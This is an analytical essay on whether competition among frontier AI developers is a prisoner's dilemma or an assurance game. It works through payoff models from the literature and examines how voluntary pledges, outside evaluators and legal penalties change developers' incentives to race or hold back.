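# Voluntary restraint and binding law as different games for AI developers

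## The games and the two kinds of restraint

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and several of their leaders now say that the competition moves too fast for safety. Voluntary restraint means that a developer slows down or takes safety measures when it has no legal duty to do so and would not be punished for failing to. Binding law means that a legislature creates such a duty and backs it with a penalty or with an order that a public authority can enforce. The two may call for the same conduct, but they differ in what happens to a developer that races ahead anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a fairly precise account of when that difference matters.

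In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced its central complaint that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios described the same problem in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game in the field, and people invoke it whenever everyone ends up doing what nobody wants. But the assurance game produces nearly the same complaints, and the way out of it is different.

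### Two developers, four outcomes

Suppose that two developers of roughly equal strength each choose between holding back and racing, without knowing the other's choice in advance. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a company as cooperating, or holding back, if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safe and responsible development, however hard it competes on research. Racing, which game theorists call defection, means dropping below that level for the sake of speed.

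What a developer gets from either choice depends on what its rival does. A three-month delay for safety tests costs little if the rival delays too, since the two then finish in the same order as before. It may cost a lot if the rival presses on. The loss comes from first-mover advantage, the extra value of reaching a capability before rivals do: customers settle in and find it costly to switch, and scarce researchers, data and hardware go to whoever is ahead. Each developer therefore faces four possible results, and these are the standard letters for what each result is worth to it:

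- R, the reward, when both developers hold back.
- T, the temptation, when it races and the other holds back.
- P, the punishment, when both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, when it holds back and the other races.

("Punishment" is the traditional label for mutual racing and does not refer to fines or courts.) The letters cover everything the developer cares about, including the chance that its own haste ends in disaster. The exact values do not matter for telling one game from another. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) tell readers to put little weight on the numbers in their payoff table beyond the ranking.

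In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs rank T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the name with a story in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for confessing while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. AI developers choosing between racing and restraint face the same problem. Racing earns a developer T instead of R if its rival holds back, and P instead of S if its rival races. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. So both race and get P, although each would have preferred R.

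That result is also stable. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A developer that stopped racing while the other continued would drop from P to S. Under mutual restraint, either developer could move from R to T by racing, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

In an assurance game, R lies above T, while P still lies above S and both players still prefer R to P. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it as the "assurance problem" in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, but either can desert and catch a hare alone. Racing no longer dominates, because a developer will want to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race.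 The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

The two games differ only in whether T is greater than R, that is, whether a developer that knew for certain its rivals were holding back would race anyway. Public statements rarely settle this. When a company says it cannot slow down alone, it implies that P > S, and when it asks for a limit on everyone, it implies that R > P. Both inequalities hold in both games, so these complaints don't justify the headline about a prisoner's dilemma.

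T could plausibly rank above or below R. A large first-mover advantage raises T. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage for their analysis, but they concede that it may not exist, and they cite work arguing that later entrants often do better because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market. Fear of disaster lowers T, since a company gains little from finishing first if it loses control of the system it rushed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the claim that racing is the dominant strategy, arguing in part that racing increases the risks to the racer itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to lean the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to race at all costs, given the stakes. Such remarks are weak evidence, though, because a developer could make them while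 still ranking T first.

Some developers may not want mutual restraint at all. If P is higher than R and racing is dominant, the players race and have no reason to regret it. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Around the time of the July statement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described tight control of AI as "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. His remark suggests that he may not see racing as a trap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the payoffs of any single round form a Deadlock. Racing harms both players only because the risk of losing everything builds up over the rounds.

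### Trust or different payoffs

A little algebra shows why the two games need different remedies. Let p be the probability that a developer gives to its rival holding back. Askell and colleagues take restraint to be rational when its expected value is higher than that of racing:

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Rearranged, the condition is

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so no value of p makes restraint the better choice. Even a developer certain that its rival will show restraint (p = 1) would race. Mutual restraint can last only if something changes the payoffs so that T is below R.

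In an assurance game both differences are positive, and restraint becomes rational once p passes a threshold:

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Players in an assurance game will cooperate if they trust each other enough. In the encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for the stag alone is worth nothing. A hunter should therefore join the stag hunt only if they think their partner is more than 75 per cent likely to come. Hunters who have no idea what their partner will do, and so treat the odds as even, will choose the hare. Players with even odds make the equivalent choice whenever T + P > R + S, and theorists then call the worse equilibrium "risk-dominant". Players in an assurance game can therefore fail to cooperate even though they all want the same outcome.

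Mutual restraint is harder to achieve with more players. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) uses Sen's version of the game, in which restraint is a player's best reply only if every other player shows restraint. Suppose a stag hunt needs five people and the payoffs are unchanged. If each of the other four is independently 90 per cent likely to turn up, all four will do so only about 66 per cent of the time, and hunting hare is still the sensible choice.

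A single developer that ranks T above R can undo the restraint of competitors that do not. The encyclopedia describes a mixed case in which racing is the dominant strategy for one player, while the other would hold back if its rival did. The second player expects its rival to race, so it races too. This is a good argument for a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competing developer at once. It is also why critics of the July statement pointed first to the limits of American law. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked why China would wait if the US companies paced themselves.

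Repetition can help developers show restraint, because they release one model after another and each can answer a rival's racing by racing in the next round. Askell and colleagues point out that this threat of retaliation makes lone defection less attractive, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. They add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, with less chance to retaliate. That caveat looks more important now than it did in 2019. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

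Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse. In that narrow sense, changing the payoffs is safer for a legislator who cannot tell which game the developers are playing. However, Han and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find in their model that private and common interests conflict only under specific conditions, and they warn that rules imposed without regard to those conditions may not have the expected effect.

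### From a pledge to an order

The Next Web reported that a former Microsoft executive wrote about the July statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." In either game, a developer that stops while its rivals continue gets S. It can, however, make a pledge on its own and hope that rivals believe it. OpenAI did so in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

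A pledge without sanctions leaves the payoffs roughly unchanged, apart from some damage to the reputation of a company that breaks it. It works mainly through p, so it depends on whether rivals can check it. Amodei's essay commits Anthropic to unilaterally giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. In his plan, limits on the pace of progress require coordination across the industry and eventually between governments. Embedded evaluators raise p but don't change T. That may be enough to produce restraint in an assurance game, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

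An industry can add sanctions of its own. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes: Responsible Care, in the chemicals industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because it has an agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. The two industries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that self-regulation owes some of its effectiveness to the state. AI companies might need more government help than the nuclear industry did. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between them are legally challenging and will require government support.

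Fines change the payoffs directly. A developer that races risks a fine whatever its rival does, so a fine lowers both T and P. Racing is still an option, and a company that expects to earn more from it than it expects to pay in fines can treat them as a cost of doing business.

When a government order stops a developer from releasing a model, the developer cannot collect the revenue that made racing attractive, however large that revenue would have been. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei argued for this kind of government power in June 2026. But an order works only if someone spots the danger before the release and the company obeys. Even then, a ban on selling a model does not by itself keep the company from using it internally.

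Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. If so, the law has changed what drug companies expect to gain from neglecting safety. Likewise, a law changes the game for AI developers only if it changes what they expect to gain. It can do that by reducing the rewards of racing, or by making each developer more confident that its rivals will hold back too.

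### What can count as evidence

Nobody can observe T, R, P and S inside a company, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models start from assumed payoffs and derive what rational players would do. Han and colleagues used a model because there was too little data on the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study whose players are countries, reduces the decision to whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of hurrying. Such a model is useful for finding which assumption drives the result, but not for testing whether that assumption is true. Most such models also limit players to either holding back or racing, whereas real restraint comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept its word.

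In laboratory experiments, researchers set the payoffs, so they know which game the participants are playing and can see whether people act as the theory predicts. But the participants have much less at stake than a company does. Company records cover decisions with real stakes, but researchers can't see the payoffs behind them, so a broken pledge could come from a developer that wanted T all along or from one that lost trust in its rivals.

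Statutes specify the maximum fine and which authority can issue an order, but not how often that authority will act or how much a developer could earn by breaking the rule. Even a very large fine may be small compared with a year's revenue from frontier models. The best evidence of whether the threat of a fine works comes from companies that have already paid such fines.

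## Models of the race without law

The type of game depends on whether racing against a restrained rival (T) is worth more to a developer than mutual restraint (R). Nobody can look up either value, so modellers calculate them from simpler quantities that people can at least argue about, such as the value of coming second or the harm from a disaster. Abraham and colleagues built one of the simplest of these models. Its players are two countries, but the arithmetic would be the same for two companies.

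### The value of speed

Each player chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that spends less effort on reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Four quantities settle what each choice is worth:

- A is the payoff to the player that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other player, which still benefits from using the technology.
- x is the chance that the slower player arrives first anyway, when only one of them accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
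- c is the cost of a catastrophe, which both players bear if either of them accelerated.

Players that move at the same pace have equal chances of arriving first. The four payoffs are therefore

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

and subtracting R from T gives

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first term, in effect the value of speed, is the extra chance of winning that a player gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by the gap between first and second place. The players are in a prisoner's dilemma if the value of speed exceeds c, and in an assurance game if it is less than c. In both games, R − P equals c, so both players would rather hold back together than race together, and P − S equals the value of speed, so neither wants to hold back alone.

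If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the value of speed is 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the game changes when c exceeds 16.

| Outcome for one developer | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival holds back | 66 | 51 |
| R: both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| P: both race | 50 | 35 |
| S: it holds back, the rival races | 34 | 19 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

A developer that knows its rival is holding back gains 6 by racing if c is 10, but loses 9 if c is 25. An assurance game makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Under the trust condition from Askell and colleagues, the required probability that the rival will hold back is, with these payoffs, the value of speed divided by c. At c = 25 that is 16/25, or 64 per cent. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back would choose restraint only if c were above 32. When c is between 16 and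 32, both developers want the same outcome but could easily fail to reach it.

The result also depends on x. If cutting corners adds little speed, so that the careful developer still arrives first 45 per cent of the time, the value of speed drops from 16 to 4 and even c = 10 gives an assurance game. People who disagree about whether AI developers face a dilemma may be disagreeing about how much time safety work takes.

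The model's most doubtful assumption is that a single racer causes the whole cost c, so a developer that holds back alone gains no safety. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might create more danger than one. If the cost is 25 with one racer and 45 with two, P falls to 15, below S at 19, and restraint becomes the better choice even against a rival that races.

### Repetition and the finish line

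When two developers face the same choice repeatedly, the threat of retaliation makes restraint easier, but the threat fails if both know which round is the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, both race in the final round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Since they will race then whatever happens, neither can deter the other from racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

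The race to AGI has a last round, but nobody knows which one it is. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance q of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. They then consider the grim trigger strategy, in which both players hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good.

Leave aside, for now, what the players earn along the way. A developer that cheats collects the value of speed only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats. Otherwise its rival starts racing too and the advantage is gone. In either case it bears the catastrophe cost in the end. Restraint therefore survives if

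c > q(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With c = 10 and a value of speed of 16, this holds as long as q, the chance of AGI in any round, is below 62.5 per cent. The same payoffs that create a prisoner's dilemma in a single round can therefore support restraint in a long race. Even with c as low as 2, restraint holds if q is below 12.5 per cent.

This is more encouraging than the one-shot model, but less so as q, the chance of a decisive advance in each round, rises. As q approaches 1, the condition turns back into the one-shot test, because a developer that cheats in the final round never faces retaliation. The model holds q constant, which is probably wrong. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, as Amodei says, q should be rising. And if both developers can foresee a date after which neither will hold back, the backward reasoning applies again. Just before that date, a developer in a dilemma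 has no future restraint to lose, so it races, and its rival anticipates this. Some uncertainty about timing helps keep the threat of retaliation effective.

Earnings before AGI may matter more to companies than anything else in the model. In the assurance game with c = 25, if q is 20 per cent, an average of four rounds pass without AGI. At the finish, mutual restraint is worth 9 more than racing alone. But if each developer commits to one pace for the whole race, and racing alone brings in more than 2.25 extra per round, the additional revenue outweighs the 9 and T is above R again. Developers who agree entirely about the dangers of AGI could therefore still face a prisoner's dilemma because of ordinary sales.

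### How likely must disaster be?

The single number c combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, separates the two. The post is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and responds to a widely shared argument by Hunter Ash. Ash argued that mutual deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a rival that secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it wins.

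In the teacher's model, winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth −W. If the winner loses control, both sides suffer a loss D. The probability of that is d. If neither side builds, nothing changes, and the payoff is zero. When both race, their equal chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the risk of doom:

R = 0

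T = (1 − d)W − dD

P = −dD

S = −(1 − d)W − dD

Racing against a restrained rival is worse than mutual restraint when dD exceeds (1 − d)W. Solving for d gives the threshold:

d > W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game once the probability of doom passes 50 per cent, which is close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

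This formula does not include the loss from being beaten. Ash's scenario, in which one side holds back and the other builds in secret, describes S, but the type of game depends on T and R. So the fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts d just above 10 per cent must be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. At 20 per cent, it needs to be about 44 per cent sure. The post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

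Others had reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race between states towards superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side can hope to win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, still found the point hard to convey because the people involved are so visibly racing.

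The algebra is sound, but the low thresholds depend on who is valuing the losses. A ratio of nine or 99 is reasonable for someone who gives full weight to human extinction. A shareholder with a purely financial view can lose only what the shares are worth. Suppose that winning would multiply a company's value by ten. W is then nine times the company's present value and D is equal to that value, so the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. A company that took this view would be in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of risk its leaders would acknowledge.

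Real decisions presumably fall between these extremes. Shareholders and executives would also die in an extinction, and most people value their lives more than their shares. But a commenter on the post pointed out that self-interest can also favour racing. Someone who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing may think that their life depends on winning and that waiting is harmful, which makes W larger and the value of mutual restraint negative.

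The post also assumes that both sides assign the same value to d, but company leaders' public estimates range from "not zero" to 10 per cent or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparably bad. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and roughly half of the researchers surveyed are on each side of it.

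That is a problem because the lower estimate tends to decide the outcome. Let W be 100 and D be 900, and suppose that one developer believes d is 20 per cent while its rival believes it is 5 per cent. For the worried developer, racing against a restrained rival is worth −100, so it would gladly join a pause. For the confident one, it is worth 50, and it races whatever its rival does. If the worried developer understands this, it races too, because racing is then worth −180 and holding back −260. Persuading only one developer of the danger therefore achieves little.

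The model also doesn't account for a developer that thinks itself safer than its rivals. Grace's TIME article describes the familiar worry that a careful company which pauses may leave the future to a reckless one. A developer that believes this assigns a lower d to its own victory than to its rival's, which raises T and lowers S. If two developers each believed this about the other, both would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than if they shared an estimate of d.

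### Companies that can watch each other

In the models so far, each developer chooses between two speeds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop continuously until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends the industry depends on how far the leading company has gone and never falls as that company advances. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it stops if and only if its rival stops. The same two companies can therefore start in a game where racing is the dominant strategy and later move into an assurance game, even if their values stay the same.

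*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up and slow down at will. Safety research advances at its own steady rate g, a fraction of the fastest possible rate of AI development. There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

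The two economists compare racing at full speed with a pattern that they call pacing. A company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. Companies that are level at the edge of safety advance together at the speed of safety research. Which pattern can last depends on the "effective hazard", a single rate of risk that summarises the danger of racing from that edge:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
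- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and full-speed racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the amount by which profits grow faster when both companies race than when both pace. If racing together would add ten percentage points a year to profit growth, pacing can last only if the hazard is at least about 10 per cent a year. Below the cutoff, both companies expect to earn more by racing together, so they are in the Deadlock described earlier and face no dilemma. Other people may still prefer that they pace, because Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that companies lose in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took account of the harm to society.

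The middle region closely resembles an assurance game. In one of their numerical examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it makes slowing down a mistake. Slowing down is more profitable than racing if the rival would respond by slowing down too.

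Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. This is a stronger reason for restraint than an assurance game provides, because it doesn't depend on trusting the rival. But if the companies start far enough ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour pacing.

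A prisoner's dilemma is hard to find in this model, largely because each company immediately sees what the other is doing. A company that breaks away gets the temptation payoff, T, only briefly before its rival responds. Real developers keep their strongest models private for some time before release, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a company can race without its rival seeing. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the lead is permanent, because the rival cannot go faster than full speed.

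At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The limit can be calculated from their formula, using the growth and discount rates from the example above and, for simplicity, a constant hazard once the companies go beyond what safety research can handle. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but the limit is much shorter at the lower hazard, so when racing is only somewhat too dangerous to be worthwhile, even brief secrecy can give a company reason to cheat. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough, and if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag.

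Outside evaluators therefore have a larger role in a continuing race than in a game played once, where they can only build trust. By reporting on unreleased models, they also shorten the time in which a cheat can build a lead, and so reduce T. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to such an arrangement.

Observing a rival does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can give a company an incentive to wait until its rival has stopped, because it then loses less by waiting. They also consider companies that suspect their rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing can both be equilibria, and greater transparency can at first remove the stopping equilibrium before further increases restore it.

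*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from which much of this literature descends, gives a starker warning about information. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each trades safety for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 (no safety) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level. A team's "enmity" is how much it minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

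If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk.

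If the two teams know each other's capabilities, with μ and e still at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. This conflicts less with *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* than it seems to, because Armstrong and colleagues have the teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival to compete but not to respond to its behaviour. In the later model, a company that can observe its rival can respond when that rival breaks away. A developer may well encourage racing by publishing how far ahead it is, but letting others check whether it has kept to an agreed pace gives them a reason to keep to it too.

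The 2013 model also helps explain why the race looked like a trap for so long. It assumes that disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be worse than defeat, and they find conditions under which each side prefers to pause if the other does.

### From states to companies

Much of this work models governments. The players are states in the RAND model, *The Manhattan Trap*, and the work of Roussel and colleagues. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China. The LessWrong post applies its argument to countries and companies. Armstrong and colleagues refer only to teams, while the two Fudenberg and Koh models are about profit-seeking companies.

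Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model companies, which must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The simpler models have the same feature. In the LessWrong post, the payoff when both developers race (P) is below zero whenever there is any risk of doom, but a developer that expects its rival to race still races, because the payoff from holding back alone (S) is lower. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts them towards speed and makes doom more likely, which agrees with Armstrong's comparison of two teams and five.

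The distinction between leaders and followers should carry over from states to companies. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call subversion, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The two sides then have different stakes, and no single label fits the game. They also find that mutual racing is most likely when the two sides are almost level, which is a concern because the AI industry's leading models are often close in capability.

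Other parts of the models of states apply poorly to companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace for the companies in their countries. A state that comes second may also fear military domination, whereas a company that comes second can still sell a good product, copy some of the leader's methods and try again with its next model. In the RAND notation, B is therefore probably closer to A for companies. If B were 60 instead of 20, the value of speed would fall from 16 to 8, and c = 10 would produce an assurance game, with T at 78 and R at 80.

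But the same change of players also lowers c, because a government has reason to count its citizens' deaths as a loss, while a company that cares only about profit counts only the end of its own business. If c fell from 10 to 5, T would rise to 83 and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

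## How an expected penalty changes the game

If a company considers only the loss of its own business when it weighs the risk of a catastrophe, it ignores most of the damage. A legal penalty can partly correct this, because the company would count the penalty as its own loss. The penalty needed to deter the company from racing depends on what it would gain by racing, which depends partly on its rivals.

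### The deterrence condition

The economic theory of penalties treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. Becker (1968) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different things to gain and lose. The theory covers tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it extends easily to companies.

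Suppose that an offence is worth Y to the offender, that the authorities catch and sanction it with probability k, and that the sanction is equivalent to losing F. The offender's expected utility is then

kU(Y − F) + (1 − k)U(Y),

where U is the value that the offender places on each level of income. A company that is indifferent to risk cares only about the average result, so the expression reduces to Y − kF. The product kF is the expected penalty. If G is the gain from defection, meaning what the company earns by breaking the rule instead of keeping it, a rational company complies when

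kF > G.

The deterrence condition is that the expected penalty must exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. If the authorities impose a $100 million fine for one violation in ten, the expected penalty is $10 million, which will not stop a company that expects to earn an extra $15 million from the violation.

Becker counted "psychic" income as well as money in the gain, Y, and this could matter a great deal for AI. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the industry's leaders describe the pursuit of AGI in existential terms. A founder who thinks the winner will decide humanity's future has a reason to race besides money, so a regulator who looked only at revenue would set the fine too low.

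Becker concluded that the best policy usually tolerates some offences, because enforcement costs money and offenders' gains also count. The case for tolerance is weaker when developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND example with a catastrophe cost of 10, a developer that races against a restrained rival gains 6 while the rival loses 26, not counting the harm to the public.

### Two thresholds

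Becker's theory treats the offender's gain as a given amount, but a developer's gain from racing depends on whether its rival also races. With the RAND payoffs (T = 66, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 34), a developer gains 6 by racing if its rival holds back (66 instead of 60) and 16 if its rival races (50 instead of 34). The deterrence condition therefore has two thresholds.

Abraham and colleagues left penalties out of their model, but adding one is simple. A developer that races loses the expected penalty, E, whatever its rival does, so T becomes 66 − E and P becomes 50 − E, while R and S stay the same.

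| Outcome for one developer | No penalty | E = 8 | E = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival holds back | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| R: both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| P: both race | 50 | 42 | 30 |
| S: it holds back, the rival races | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint is dominant |

Once E exceeds 6, a developer that expects its rival to show restraint prefers to do the same, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Once E exceeds 16, restraint is the better choice even if the rival races. These payoffs rest on invented inputs, so the thresholds illustrate the mechanism but are no guide to how large a real fine should be.

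At an expected penalty of 20, both developers hold back and neither is penalized. Each gets 60, which is 10 more than when both raced. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a law that would penalize it for racing. In a Deadlock, where developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, a large enough penalty would also produce restraint, but it would leave the developers worse off, and they would probably fight it.

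Between the thresholds, whether a developer holds back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. With these payoffs, it must believe the probability of its rival's restraint is at least (16 − E)/10, which is 80 per cent at E = 8 and 50 per cent at E = 11. Each additional unit of expected penalty lowers the required probability by ten percentage points, so a developer needs little trust when the penalty is just below the upper threshold.

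The upper penalty threshold equals the value of speed, and the lower one equals the value of speed minus the catastrophe cost. If that cost is 25 instead of 10, the game is an assurance game even with no penalty, but the upper threshold is still 16. A higher catastrophe cost makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but it doesn't reduce the penalty needed to restrain a developer whose rival is racing, because in this model the rival has already created the danger.

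The fine has to be larger than the expected penalty because a racing developer may escape punishment. If the authorities catch and sanction a racing developer one time in four, the fine must exceed 24 to create an assurance game and 64 to make restraint dominant. A fine of 64 is more than a developer's expected payoff when both hold back. If the chance is one in ten, the fines must exceed 60 and 160, and 160 is well above the prize of 100 for arriving first.

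### A law that binds one developer of two

Suppose the expected penalty of 20 applies to only one developer, perhaps because the other is outside the country's jurisdiction. The bound developer holds back, since restraint is its dominant strategy. The unbound one still races, because racing earns it 66 and restraint would earn it 60. The bound developer ends up with 34, less than the 50 it would have had if both had raced without a penalty.

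The two payoffs add up to 100, as they did when both developers raced. The law has moved 16 from one company to the other without reducing the danger. The danger stays the same because of the RAND assumption that a single racer causes the whole catastrophe cost. If a second racer adds to the risk, holding one back reduces the danger somewhat, though the company that obeys still bears the loss.

A weaker law that covers one developer achieves even less. At E = 8, the bound developer knows that its rival will race, and it prefers racing and risking the fine (42) to holding back (34). Both developers still race, and the law only lowers the bound developer's payoff from 50 to 42. That developer could reasonably support a penalty of 20 for everyone, which would raise its payoff from 50 to 60, and oppose one that applied to it alone.

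Partial coverage looks much better if the catastrophe cost is 25, because the developers then start in an assurance game. An expected penalty of 20 again makes restraint dominant for the bound developer. Its rival, knowing this, prefers mutual restraint (60) to racing alone (51), so it also holds back, even though it faces no penalty. In this case, the law makes the first developer's promise of restraint believable. Whether a country should act before others do therefore depends on how developers beyond its reach rank racing alone (T) and mutual restraint (R).

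### How penalties lose their force

The probability k is the product of the probabilities that someone notices the breach, that investigators then prove it, and that an authority then decides to impose the penalty. If each step succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, k is about one in four. Skipped safety work inside a company is harder to observe than smoke from a factory, so the first step may well be the least likely to succeed.

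For a company that is indifferent to risk, doubling the fine makes up for halving k. Becker shows that this isn't true for other companies. A 50 per cent chance of losing 40 and a 25 per cent chance of losing 80 cost the same on average, but a cautious company prefers the first and a gambler prefers the second. Better detection therefore deters gamblers more than an equal percentage increase in the fine. Some AI start-ups are probably gamblers, since their investors accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of enormous success.

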